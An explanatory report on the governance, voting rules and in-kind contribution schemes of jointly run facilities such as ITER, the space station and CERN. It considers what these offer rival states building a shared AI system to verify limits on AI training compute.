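# How rival states have jointly run technical facilities, and what this offers a shared AI verifier

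## The facilities, their members, and what an AI verifier would be

A joint technical facility is a laboratory, machine or institute that several states pay for and govern together. Most belong to allies, but a few have included rivals. Americans and Russians have lived together aboard the International Space Station since 2000. China, Russia and the United States are making parts for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. Israel and Iran, which have no diplomatic relations, both joined an X-ray laboratory in Jordan.

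States usually run such facilities jointly to share the cost. Mark Uhran, a former NASA manager for the space station, told Robinson (2019) that these are projects for which "no nation alone can bear the cost, or the risk". Robinson's doctoral thesis, *Science Mega-Project Communities; Mechanisms of Effective Global Collaboration?*, draws on more than seventy interviews about the space station, ITER and the European particle physics laboratory CERN. He argues that these three went ahead while so many international institutions were stuck partly because the scientists had plans ready when the major powers' interests shifted. The funding rules also let governments commit to a project and keep support for it at home. Robinson chose the three because he already thought them effective, so his interviews provide little evidence of how often similar attempts fail.

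These facilities have lately become interesting as possible models for verifying agreements on artificial intelligence. If rival states agree to limit what they do with AI, each will want to know whether the other is complying. One way to find out would be to use an AI system that they build and run together. How useful the existing facilities are as a guide depends on how much control the rivals in them really shared.

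### Six facilities, from the most shared control to the least

ITER is being built to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, can work as a source of energy. Seven members signed its founding treaty in Paris on 21 November 2006: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States, and the European Union acting through Euratom, its atomic energy community. The treaty took full effect on 24 October 2007. It created an intergovernmental organisation that can sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name on the territory of every member. According to ITER's *Status of Organization*, all seven have representatives on the governing Council, and a new member can join only if the Council is unanimous. ITER is the only one of the three largest projects (the others are CERN and the space station) in which the United States, China and Russia all vote.

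Europe bears 45.6 percent of ITER's construction cost and the other six members 9.1 percent each. According to ITER, nine-tenths of this arrives as finished components, systems or buildings. These are contributions in kind, a term that also covers services and people a member supplies instead of money. Each member has set up a Domestic Agency, with its own staff and budget, that orders the member's share from industry and delivers it. Nobody can state the total cost with confidence, because the seven agencies pay their own suppliers at their own prices. Common estimates start at about 20 billion euros. An American official put the figure at 65 billion dollars in 2018, which ITER disputed. Every member has access to all the results and intellectual property, whatever its share of the cost.

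A host state is the state on whose territory a facility stands, which for ITER is France. A host-state agreement is the treaty that sets the facility's legal status, immunities, access and services there. ITER's is its Headquarters Agreement with the French government. Some countries take part without a seat on the Council. Australia, Kazakhstan and Canada have technical cooperation agreements, and Switzerland returned on 1 January 2026 by joining the European Domestic Agency. Britain stopped taking part after it left the European Union and Euratom.

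SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan, is much smaller than ITER, but its members have worse relations with one another. It is a synchrotron, a ring in which fast electrons give off intense light, mostly X-rays, that scientists use to study proteins, materials and archaeological objects. It was formally established in 2004 under the sponsorship of UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, and opened in 2017 with eight members: Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey. Several of these do not recognise one another, but all have seats on its council. SESAME is an intergovernmental organisation modelled on CERN. It cost about 100 million dollars, which is low partly because it used second-hand equipment from European laboratories.

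The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) is the Cold War case. Scientific bodies from twelve countries of East and West founded it in 1972, and it occupies a former palace at Laxenburg, near Vienna. Its researchers build computer models of problems that cross borders, such as energy supply and pollution. The American and Soviet academies of sciences paid equal dues and had equal standing, which on paper is as even a division as any rivals have managed. But the two governments were sharing much less than the members of ITER do. IIASA is a non-governmental institute whose members are academies and similar bodies, it cost only a few million dollars a year in its first decade, and it had no large machine and no secrets worth stealing.

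The rivals at the space station divided control more than they shared it. The station is a laboratory in low Earth orbit whose first module went up in 1998, and estimates of its full cost usually exceed 100 billion dollars. The project began in January 1984, when the American president invited "friends and allies" to take part. The United States, Canada, Japan and a group of European states signed a first agreement in 1988. They invited Russia on 6 December 1993, and Russia accepted eleven days later. The present agreement, which the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces as a schedule, has five partners, counting the European governments as one.

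Under that agreement the United States leads overall management and coordination. Each partner still owns the elements it provides, which make up its partner segment. It registers them as its own space objects and keeps legal control over them and over its own nationals aboard. National space agencies do the work under memoranda that NASA has signed separately with each of the others, and there is no space station organisation comparable to ITER's. A company or government from a non-partner country can use a partner's laboratory module only if all the partners agree. China is not a partner, and an American law keeps it out of NASA's projects.

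The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which opened in 1994. A sister centre in Kyiv followed. Both are treaty organisations, created to pay people who had designed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for the Soviet Union to do civilian research, so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. The Moscow centre put more than 800 million dollars into projects. Russia had a seat on the board, but the other parties provided nearly all the money and so had most of the say over which projects went ahead. Russia left in 2015 and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

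The last facility, CERN, is the one people most often name as a model for international work on AI. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, on the edge of Geneva, for research in particle physics. By 2025 it had 25 member states, an annual budget of more than a billion Swiss francs, and the largest particle accelerator in the world. Neither Russia nor the United States has ever been a member. Russia was an observer with a cooperation agreement, under which its institutes built equipment and its physicists worked on the experiments, but it had no vote. CERN let that agreement lapse in 2024, after the invasion of Ukraine. European governments have cooperated at CERN for decades, and have worked with outside partners on terms the members set, but Washington, Moscow and Beijing have never submitted to a common decision there.

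| Facility | Start | Rivals with a say | Extent of shared control | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Treaty 2006, in force 2007 | United States, China, Russia, India | One council over the whole project; members make the parts separately | Intergovernmental organisation |
| SESAME | 2004, opened 2017 | Israel, Iran, Turkey, Cyprus and others | One council over the whole laboratory | Intergovernmental organisation |
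| IIASA | 1972 | American and Soviet academies | Equal standing, low stakes | Non-governmental institute |
| Space station | First module 1998 | United States, Russia | United States leads; each partner controls its own segment | Agreement among governments, no joint organisation |
| Science centres | 1992 (Moscow) | United States, Russia | Joint board; one side supplies most of the money | Treaty organisations |
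| CERN | 1954 | None: Russia an observer only | Members decide, outside partners contribute | Intergovernmental organisation |

The United States and China are the two states that matter most for an agreement on AI, and ITER is the only facility in this table that includes both. ITER has not yet run its reactor, so its record covers how rivals build a facility together. Evidence of how rivals operate one from day to day comes mainly from the space station, where the rivals are the United States and Russia.

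### What an AI verifier would do

An AI verifier is an AI system, with its hardware and operators, that rival states rely on to judge whether each is keeping an agreement. No such system exists.

Suppose two states agree not to train any single AI model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Data centres keep records that would help check this, including how many chips were running, for how long, under what load, and how much data passed between them. A chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, doing useful work at 40 percent of that rate, performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ useful operations in a hundred days. A training run at the limit would therefore occupy roughly 290,000 such chips for a hundred days, which is hard to hide from someone who has unfalsified records.

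The hard part is interpreting the records, because the same chips also answer customers' requests, which is legal under this agreement. A state that wanted to cheat could split one training run among several sites, label it as something else, or leave a building out of the records. The logs of a large data centre are far too long for people to read. The verifier would read both states' records, look for the patterns that a training run leaves, and report for each state that it kept the limit, that it broke the limit, or that the records are inconclusive.

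Neither state would want the other to see the records, since they would reveal commercial and perhaps military work. Arms control specialists faced the same problem when they needed a way for an inspector to confirm that an object was a nuclear warhead without learning its design. They solved it with the information barrier, equipment that measures a secret object and shows only an agreed result, such as yes or no. An AI verifier would also be an information barrier, but its inner workings would be much more complicated, making it harder for either side to be sure what the equipment is doing.

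A shared system of this kind is only one way to check an AI agreement. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and note that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Whatever the approach, they want governments to turn their goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. For example, a promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague to check, so governments might instead agree to a cap of 10²⁷ operations. Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. This would be a smaller undertaking than running one machine together, and it could well come first.

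A joint verifier involves three tasks, and states could succeed at one and fail at another.

Building the verifier means choosing the chips, writing the software, training the model and assembling the system. The worry at this stage is that a state could sabotage the verifier by hiding something in a component it supplies. The builders would also face export controls, the national laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical data to other countries. American controls already cover the advanced chips that a verifier might need.

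Running the verifier means deciding where it stands, who supplies its records, who repairs and updates it, and who may switch it off. Some of the operators would probably come on secondment, as employees lent by member states to the joint organisation. The members would also need a rule for decisions, which might be a vote weighted by each member's contribution or a veto, which lets any member stop a decision by withholding its vote. With a veto, much depends on the default, meaning what continues or stops when the members cannot agree. For example, a dispute between the two states over a software update is a nuisance if the old version keeps running, but if the verifier stops until they settle it, a state that has just broken the limit has a strong reason to prolong the dispute.

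The leaders who must believe the verifier's output will not have built or run it. A president or a general staff would have to accept a report that the other side is complying, and hold back in response, or accept a report that their own side has cheated. Good engineering and honest operation help, but a government may reject a correct answer because it dislikes the answer or suspects the engineers. The six facilities have given rivals plenty of practice at building and running equipment together, but none of them exists to judge its own members.

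### The talks between the United States and China in 2026

Until recently, all this would have interested only specialists. In September 2026, President Xi Jinping visited Washington for a three-day summit with President Trump. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported during the visit that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. When the summit ended, both governments announced a channel for handling incidents involving AI and another AI dialogue in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted.

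The presidents met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. The most specific commitment came from the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

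Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press in September that the stress on working-level contacts looked like an effort to make stability more durable. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, was less impressed by Shenzhen. She called the military pledge "the lowest imaginable bar" and expects more from companies and researchers who share safety findings without a treaty. She may be right about the near term, since none of the commitments the two governments announced came with a means of checking it, and a joint facility would be a far larger step than a hotline. But a pledge about autonomous weapons, or any later limit on training, raises the question of how each side would know the other was complying, and the two governments now at least meet often enough for it to be raised. The next occasion is the G20 summit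 in Miami in mid-December, which Xi will attend, according to a statement by Trump in RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

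## Votes, vetoes and what happens without agreement

The councils and boards that run joint facilities mostly try to agree without voting. Their formal rules matter when that fails, and to some extent beforehand, because a member who expects to lose a vote has a reason to settle early. The rules determine who can pass a decision, who can block it, and the default, which is what happens until the members agree. If a council cannot agree on next year's budget, for example, spending might stop or continue at last year's level. A member who wants to cut the budget has the same vote in both cases but much more bargaining power if spending would stop.

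### The space station

The space station's rules grew out of an argument over how much the United States should control. Ferrazzani and Farand (2014), two European Space Agency (ESA) lawyers who followed the talks, recall in *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA)* that the Americans were ready to claim legal authority over the whole station when negotiations began in the mid-1980s. The other governments objected, and after some months each government kept authority over what it supplied. The Europeans also remembered Spacelab, the laboratory they had built for the American shuttle. NASA had been able to impose changes on it, and ESA had lost control of the schedule and the costs. This time the Europeans proposed a "genuine partnership", in which each partner keeps control of its own programme, and the phrase went into the agreement.

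NASA's memoranda with its partner agencies contain the detailed rules. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) between the two rivals' agencies, NASA and the Russian Space Agency, has separate procedures for designing the station and for operating it.

The Space Station Control Board, which NASA chairs, controlled design decisions on the technical requirements, the order of assembly and the way the parts connect until the station was complete and its first checks were over. The chair must make every effort to reach consensus but may decide without it. The Russian agency can then appeal to a committee with one American and one Russian co-chair, who must decide together. Until they do, Russia need not carry out the decision on its own elements, but NASA may go ahead on the American ones. Under the agreement among the governments, which the Government of Canada reproduces, a partner may settle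 a design matter without the board if it concerns only that partner's element and the joint programme documents do not cover it.

Each side is fairly free to act inside its own modules, but has something close to a veto where the modules meet. Suppose the board orders a new type of smoke detector throughout the station, and Russia appeals. NASA can still fit the new detectors in the American modules while the Russian modules keep the old ones. But if the order concerns the connection between an American and a Russian module, NASA can change only its own half, which is useless unless Russia changes the other. The two agencies therefore agreed to jointly write and sign the documents that specify how their parts fit together.

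The Multilateral Coordination Board makes operating decisions. All five partner agencies sit on it, and NASA is again the chair. Once a year it approves a plan for running and using the station. A panel below it handles operations by consensus and refers whatever it cannot settle to the board, though the agencies agreed that the panel should routinely settle everything itself. If the board cannot reach consensus in the time available, the chair may decide. A partner that disagrees can open formal consultations, and while these last it may decline to apply the decision to its own elements. The others carry on, because under a separate article a dispute does not suspend a decision unless NASA and the Russian agency agree to suspend it. NASA and ESA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) contains the same right to decline, so this was not a special concession to Russia.

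By default, then, a contested decision takes effect everywhere except on the objector's own property. How much power this gives a partner depends on what it owns. A NASA manager of the station programme told Defense Media Network that all the propulsion aboard was Russian, and that NASA had cancelled its own backup to stay within budget. An order from the chair to raise the station's orbit would therefore have had little effect without Russian consent. A partner that owned only a laboratory would have had the same legal right to refuse an order, but the station would have kept flying without its cooperation.

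The chair cannot decide political questions, or any others that are "not primarily technical or programmatic". The partners can only consult on these. The memorandum with Russia gives two examples. One is whether outsiders may use a module, which requires every partner's consent, so the default is no. The other is whether a planned use is peaceful. The partner that provided the element decides this, but it may not use this power to cut the others off from shared resources such as electricity. Ferrazzani and Farand describe letters, exchanged in 1988 and again in 1998, confirming that a partner may keep an experiment it does not consider peaceful out of its own laboratory. The clause limiting the chair's power contains no test for telling a political question from a technical one, so a partner that expects the chair to rule against it has a reason to call the question political.

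In an emergency, by contrast, the agencies follow procedures prepared in advance and consult if none fits. If there is no time to consult, or they still disagree when time runs out, NASA decides what is necessary to protect the station and crew. The emergency clause does not repeat the partners' right to hold back. NASA's ASK Magazine (2013) explained that somebody has to be responsible for clear and timely decisions, and that NASA has the final say because it is the biggest contributor.

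Consultations start with officials designated by the agency heads, then move up to the heads themselves and to governments. If governments also fail to settle the dispute, the partners may try conciliation, mediation or arbitration, but only in a form that those concerned agree on. In 1988 Canada and the European governments promised each other that they would submit disputes to arbitration, but they did not repeat the promise when they signed the new agreement in 1998. A dispute can therefore stay open as long as one side wants, and a partner can keep declining to apply the decision to its own elements.

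In practice the partners have rarely tested any of this. Ferrazzani and Farand wrote in 2014 that decision-making had been orderly, "without a trace of dispute". That is encouraging, but both were lawyers for one of the partners, and they also noted that the United States could use its lead role to impose specifications on the others, along with the cost of meeting them. The partners may have had few formal disputes because they agreed, or because they knew how the chair would rule and gave way. The chair's restraint probably helped too. The manager who spoke to Defense Media Network said he had tried to treat the partners equally and not always favour NASA.

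### ITER

ITER has no member in NASA's position. According to ITER, the chair and vice-chair of its Council rotate among the seven members. Under the 2006 draft rules, the chair runs the meeting without representing a country and cannot break a deadlock.

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) divides the Council's decisions into two groups. For one group all seven members must agree, which gives each of them a veto. It covers:

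- the appointment or replacement of the Director-General, who runs the organisation, and any extension of the term
- the staff regulations, the rules for managing resources, the main management structure and the size of the staff
- the total budget for each phase of the project, and any change in how the members share the cost
- the admission of new members, cooperation agreements with outsiders, and proposals to amend the treaty
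- loans and guarantees
- policy on peaceful use and non-proliferation, including proposals to add ITER technology to international export-control lists
- compensation arrangements, waivers of legal immunity, and any further powers that the Council needs
- the Council's own rules of procedure, including the voting system

The members must first try for consensus on everything else, and if they fail they take a weighted vote. This covers the annual budget, senior appointments below the Director-General, technical documents that supplement the original design, and the rules on intellectual property. Broadly, the others can outvote a member on how the project runs, but they cannot make it pay a larger share or accept a new partner. Some decisions need the consent of particular members as well as the vote. The members concerned must consent to moving the manufacture of a component from one member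 to another, and to the detailed arrangements for the field teams that ITER sets up on members' territory. The host must consent to decisions on safety and licensing.

The treaty contains no voting figures, only the principle that votes should reflect contributions. The figures below come from the draft rules that the negotiators had prepared by April 2006, which the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) reproduces. The Council could adopt different figures if all seven members agreed. In August 2026 Renouveau & Démocratie (2026), a union of European Union staff, complained that the Commission keeps repeating that it cannot decide alone and has no veto. This is a small piece of evidence consistent with the draft, under which Europe could not block a weighted vote alone.

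While ITER is under construction, Euratom has three votes and each of the other six members has one. A measure needs six of the nine votes to pass, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. ITER is still under construction, and it reported that assembly and installation were high on the agenda when its Council met in June 2026.

Passing a measure takes six of the nine votes. Euratom has three and the other six members have one each, so Euratom can pass a measure with any three of them. The other six can also pass one without Euratom if they all agree. Blocking takes four votes, so Euratom needs only one ally to block a measure, while four of the other members must join to block one without it. Two non-host rivals, such as the United States and Russia, cannot block a measure together. Even if China joined them, the remaining four members would still have six votes.

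The number of votes a member has is a poor measure of its influence. The Shapley index, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, is a better one. If the members come out in favour of a measure one at a time, in random order, the member that brings the total to six is pivotal, because the measure then passes. A member's index is the proportion of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

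Seven members can line up in 5,040 orders. Euratom is pivotal if three, four or five others have already backed the measure, because its three votes then raise the total from below six to six or more. With fewer than three ahead of it, the total still falls short, and with all six ahead of it, the measure has already passed. Euratom is therefore pivotal when it comes fourth, fifth or sixth. It is equally likely to be in any of the seven places, so its index is 3/7, or 2,160 orders. The other six members share the remaining 4/7 equally, so each has an index of 2/21, or 480 orders.

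Euratom has a third of the votes but about 43 percent of the voting power, which happens to be close to its share of the construction cost. The Commission said the system respects members' contributions without letting any one member dominate, and during construction it does this rather well.

Once ITER is operating, Euratom would have six votes, Japan and the United States three each, and China, India, South Korea and Russia two each. A measure would need 11 of the 20 votes, from at least four members, to pass. Japan and the United States, which get a third vote, also pay a larger share of the operating cost, at 13 percent each compared with 10 percent for each of the four members with two votes.

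That extra vote would never change a result. Euratom and any three others always win, because they have at least 12 votes. Euratom and only two others always lose, because the rule requires four members. Without Euratom, any five members win with at least 11 votes, and any four lose with at most 10. The result therefore depends only on whether Euratom is in favour and how many others are, so under these rules the United States would have the same power as Russia. Euratom would be pivotal only when it came fourth or fifth, which lowers its index to 2/7. It would also need two allies to block a measure, compared with one during construction.

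| Member | Construction: share of cost | Votes | Shapley index | Operation: share of cost | Votes | Shapley index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | 5/11 (45%) | 3 of 9 (33%) | 3/7 (43%) | 34% | 6 of 20 (30%) | 2/7 (29%) |
| Japan, United States (each) | 1/11 (9%) | 1 of 9 (11%) | 2/21 (10%) | 13% | 3 of 20 (15%) | 5/42 (12%) |
| China, India, South Korea, Russia (each) | 1/11 (9%) | 1 of 9 (11%) | 2/21 (10%) | 10% | 2 of 20 (10%) | 5/42 (12%) |

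The index describes the voting rules before anyone knows which members will side together, so it treats every order as equally likely. This makes it weaker as a forecast, because real governments have allies and rivals. If Japan and South Korea nearly always sided with Euratom, for instance, Euratom would need only one more member to pass a measure during construction, and its real influence would be greater than 3/7. The index also doesn't apply to decisions that need unanimity, where every member has the same veto.

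The draft rules contain several different defaults, and the most carefully drafted one covers the annual budget. If the Council has not adopted a budget when the year begins, ITER may still enter into new commitments, up to a quarter of the previous year's amount plus a twelfth for each month that has passed. If the previous year's figure was 600 million euros, ITER could commit 150 million in January, a total of 300 million by the end of March, and the full 600 million after nine months. It would also keep paying its existing contracts, and the members would have to advance the money. Members therefore cannot stop the project by stalling the budget, but they can hinder it if it needs to spend much more than it did the year before.

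The Director-General serves a five-year term, which the Council can extend once. Dismissal, extension and the choice of a successor all require unanimity. Without agreement, the Director-General therefore stays in office until the term ends, and the post then falls vacant. During the term, a single friendly government can prevent dismissal even if the other six want it. When the term ends, a single hostile government can block the extension and then every proposed successor.

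The draft also lets the chair circulate a proposal in writing between meetings, with thirty days for replies. On ordinary matters, silence counts as consent as long as the Council's secretary has confirmed that the proposal arrived. A single written objection stops the proposal from passing this way. Matters that need unanimity require every member's written consent, so silence counts as refusal.

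### CERN

CERN relies much more on ordinary majorities. Under its rules of procedure, which took effect in July 2023 (CERN, 2023), each member state has one vote, regardless of how much it pays. A state that falls too far behind on its contributions automatically loses its vote until it has paid off enough of the debt.

Only admitting a new member and amending the founding convention need every member's agreement. Most other important decisions need two-thirds of all members, or 17 of the 25, so a state that abstains or stays away makes them harder to pass. These include starting a new programme, appointing or dismissing the Director-General, setting the scale of contributions, and signing cooperation agreements with outside countries. The annual budget needs two-thirds of the states that vote, and all other decisions need a simple majority of them, so abstentions don't count. A meeting needs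 13 members present. If only 13 came and all of them voted, nine could adopt the budget and seven could take a routine decision.

CERN differs most from ITER in how it decides on money and leadership. One government can prevent ITER from appointing a Director-General or changing its cost shares, while blocking the same decisions at CERN takes nine. A government that joins CERN therefore accepts that the others may change its contribution against its will. This is a large concession, but presumably an easier one for European states that work together in many other bodies, where the losers of one vote can expect to win another. No member has to worry that a hostile great power will assemble a majority against it, since Russia, the United States and China have no vote.

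Even at CERN, the Council can require consensus on politically delicate questions, and it has done so when deciding whether to admit countries as associate members. It defines consensus as general support, without a vote and without any member voicing an objection. A single state can then block the decision, but only if it objects openly.

When CERN is deadlocked, things usually stay as they are, but the rules limit how long a deadlock can hold up some proposals. Certain proposals need a positive recommendation from the Finance Committee. If the committee does not give one, the Council discusses the proposal and sends it back for more work. If the committee again does not recommend it, the Council may vote on it anyway.

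### When there are only two members

Weighted votes and majority rules can settle disagreements among several members, but not between two equal ones. Suppose each has 50 votes. If measures need 51 or more votes to pass, both members must support them, so each has a veto. If measures need 50 or fewer, either member can pass anything alone, including a measure that cancels what the other has just passed.

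Unequal voting weights do not help either. If one side has 60 votes and the other 40, a threshold of 51 lets the larger side decide everything, and a threshold above 60 gives both sides a veto again. However the votes are distributed, there are only three possible outcomes with two members: both must agree, one of them decides alone, or either can act without the other. Few governments would let a rival decide alone on anything important, and letting either side act without the other does not work for a decision that has to bind both, which leaves the mutual veto.

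Adding a third member changes this, though perhaps not in the way the rivals would like. If the rivals have 49 votes each, a neutral state has two, and a measure again needs 51, any two of the three can pass it. Across all the orders in which the three could vote, the neutral state casts the deciding vote in a third, as often as each rival does. Whenever the rivals disagree, it decides. They would argue fiercely over which state to choose, and each would keep worrying that the other had won it over. ITER spreads this risk over seven members, but they still insisted on unanimity for the decisions they cared about most.

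Where each side has a veto, a change goes through only if both prefer it to the default, so the side that is happier with the default can wait. Suppose two states own an observatory in equal shares. After paying its half of the costs, the first gains $10 million a year from it and the second gains $2 million. If the observatory closes unless both renew its funding each year, the second state can demand a good deal in return for its signature, because refusing to sign would lose it $2 million but cost its partner $10 million. If the observatory stays open unless both vote to close it, the second state loses this leverage, because it can't close the observatory alone.

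Carrying on is not always the better default, because if the observatory became a burden to the second state, that state would have to keep paying until its partner released it. A default based on who owns what, as on the space station, lets each side act separately for a while, because many decisions can apply to some modules and not to others. That default would not help two states that shared a single telescope and disagreed about where to point it. They would need a rule for that dispute, such as alternating nights.

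Negotiators can choose a different default for each kind of decision, as ITER's negotiators did for its budget and its Director-General. This is easier at the start, because once a dispute has begun, both sides know which default would favour them, and each would need the other's consent to change it.

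## Contributions in kind and ownership of the parts

A government that joins a shared facility usually prefers supplying parts to paying cash. The money then goes to its own companies, which makes the spending easier to defend at home, and those companies learn to make something new. ITER says it has members supply parts because it wants industry in each of them to be ready to build the next reactor, a prototype power station. Building a part at home also lets a member keep control of the budget instead of handing it to a council on which its rivals vote.

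The disadvantage is that many separate suppliers have to make the pieces of one machine. This matters more when the pieces must fit together tightly. At ITER they must fit to within millimetres, while the space station's modules meet at a few connections.

### How ITER's members divide the work

ITER's cost shares are 5/11 for Euratom and 1/11 for each other member. These fractions arose because the members agreed that Europe would bear 50 percent of the construction cost and everyone else 10 percent. Those percentages add up to 100 for six members, but India had joined the talks in December 2005 as the seventh, which brought the total to 110. According to the European Commission, the members therefore split the estimated cost into eleven equal parts, of which Europe covers five. They kept the surplus 10 percent as a reserve, which the Council can use only by unanimous decision.

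The estimated cost was about 3.6 billion dollars at January 1989 prices, so Europe owed 1.6 billion and each of the others 325 million. The negotiators divided ITER's components into about 90 procurement packages, each with an agreed value and one or more members responsible for it. A member earns credit when its Domestic Agency completes an agreed stage of the work and ITER approves it. The credit is set at the agreed value, adjusted for inflation, regardless of what the member spent.

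For example, the negotiators valued the main vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the fusion reaction, at 124 million 1989 dollars. It has nine sectors, so each is worth roughly 14 million. If one member's supplier charges twice that and another's charges half, both members still earn the same credit per sector. Fixed credit spares the members arguments about one another's prices, and a member whose supplier runs over budget has to cover the excess itself. But it also gives each member a reason to spend as little as it can on a part that will still pass inspection. ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation* noted that most of the governments do not have to publish what they pay. This is partly why estimates of the total cost differ so much.

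The European Court of Auditors warned in October 2025 that Europe's bill had risen by 4.2 billion euros to 25.8 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global*). Multiplying this by 11/5 gives about 57 billion euros for all seven members. That total is right only if the auditors' figure covers construction alone and Chinese and Indian factories charge European prices, which is unlikely.

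The members often split a component so that several of them would learn to make it, even though giving it all to the best maker would have cost less. The extreme case is the superconducting cable for the large D-shaped magnets around the vessel, which six members set up to make. Japan took 25 percent of it, Europe, Russia and South Korea 20 percent each, the United States 8 percent and China 7 percent.

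Other components have a single supplier. India alone makes the cryostat, the vacuum container that surrounds the reactor. Some of these suppliers also depend on each other. The United States builds the central solenoid, the tall magnet in the middle of the machine, from cable that only Japan makes.

The negotiators saw that some work would suffer if they divided it, so they decided the central organisation should buy whatever needed closely integrated design or installation on site. They set aside about 11 percent of the value of the components for this, including the control and data system and most of the assembly work.

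### The vacuum vessel, from allocation to acceptance

In 2006 the negotiators assigned 80 percent of the main vessel to Europe and 20 percent to South Korea, which came to seven sectors for Europe and two for South Korea. India was to supply the shielding, and South Korea and Russia were to supply the ports, the openings through which equipment reaches the plasma. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that Europe handed two of its sectors to South Korea in 2016, leaving Europe with five and South Korea with four.

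The members had also agreed how to order such a part. The Domestic Agency and the central organisation sign a Procurement Arrangement, which sets out the work, the quality requirements, the schedule and who pays for changes and delays. The agency then chooses a manufacturer and signs the contract. The central organisation helps to assess the bidders and checks on progress, mainly through its field teams.

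The central organisation is ultimately responsible for the quality of everything in the reactor, but the manufacturer usually answers to the Domestic Agency. The organisation can release payments or stop the work only if the agency has agreed to hand over technical control. If an agency gets into difficulty, it must try to agree on a recovery plan with the Director-General. If that fails, it must pay the organisation to obtain the part another way. This protects the project's budget reasonably well, but not its schedule, since finding a new manufacturer for a unique component takes years.

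Each vessel sector is more than 14 metres high and weighs 440 tonnes. The manufacturer builds each sector in four segments and joins them with more than 1.6 kilometres of welding. Korea delivered its first sector in 2020. ITER then had to combine each sector with two of the D-shaped magnets and a thermal shield, a set of silver-coated steel panels that protects the very cold magnets from the vessel's heat. Korea supplied all the thermal shields under the 2006 allocation.

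In December 2021, tests at the ITER site revealed leaks in three of the shields' cooling pipes. *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues*, by Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues, reports that engineers traced the leaks to cracks running through the pipe wall. Chlorides, which can remain after silver coating, had corroded metal that was already under stress from welding. The engineers later found shallower cracks in other pipes. The shields have about 23 kilometres of piping, and nobody would be able to reach it for repairs once the reactor was assembled.

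At almost the same time, engineers found that the first three sectors delivered were the wrong shape along the edges where sectors join. The machines that were to weld the sectors together need very regular edges, and in places the tools would have collided with the vessel. In slides that accompanied the paper, Noh (2025) attributed this to the manufacturers cutting the edges of the four segments before welding the segments together, without allowing for the way metal shrinks after welding.

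According to ITER's *Vacuum vessel repair*, all nine sectors, Korean and European, had the fault to some degree because the manufacturers had used the same welding techniques. Having two suppliers therefore did not protect against this mistake. It might have if Europe had started much later than Korea and learned from the result, but Europe's sectors were already well advanced by the time anyone understood the problem.

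ITER had lowered its first complete module into the reactor pit in May 2022. Engineers hoped to correct the edges inside the pit, but there was too little room for the tools. That autumn, ITER decided to lift the module out and take it apart, although it expected this to delay the project by about three years.

The sectors were too big to send back to a factory, so repairers brought the tools to them. Welders added metal where an edge fell short, and technicians then cut the edges to shape with portable milling machines clamped to the sector. For the shields, repairers removed all the cooling pipes, cut two millimetres off the panels beneath them and welded on new pipes of a more resistant steel. ITER also ordered two new sets of shields in case the repair failed.

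The repair also ran into problems. Some panels corroded on the way to the repair firm after customs inspectors left them in the humid air of a port, and the silver coating turned out to be thinner than ITER had specified. The engineers removed the silver and polished the steel, which keeps out heat almost as well. Assembly resumed in September 2024.

It is hard to say how much these defects contributed to ITER's new schedule. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (July 2024) listed the causes as the pandemic, components that proved harder to make than expected, over-optimistic planning, and quality problems in "design, manufacturing, and project culture". The French nuclear regulator had also briefly halted assembly in early 2022 over radiation shielding, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

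| Milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, a brief low-power test | 2034, research with a more complete machine |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for a power-producing reactor | 2035 | 2039 |

The nine-year gap in the first row overstates the delay, because the 2025 test would have had little scientific value. The later milestones slipped by three and four years. The repairs took about three years and were clearly a major cause, but ITER had already admitted in October 2020, more than a year before the first leak, that it could not meet the 2025 date. The pandemic was another cause. The Director-General put the extra cost to the central organisation at 5 billion euros, without a separate figure for the repairs.

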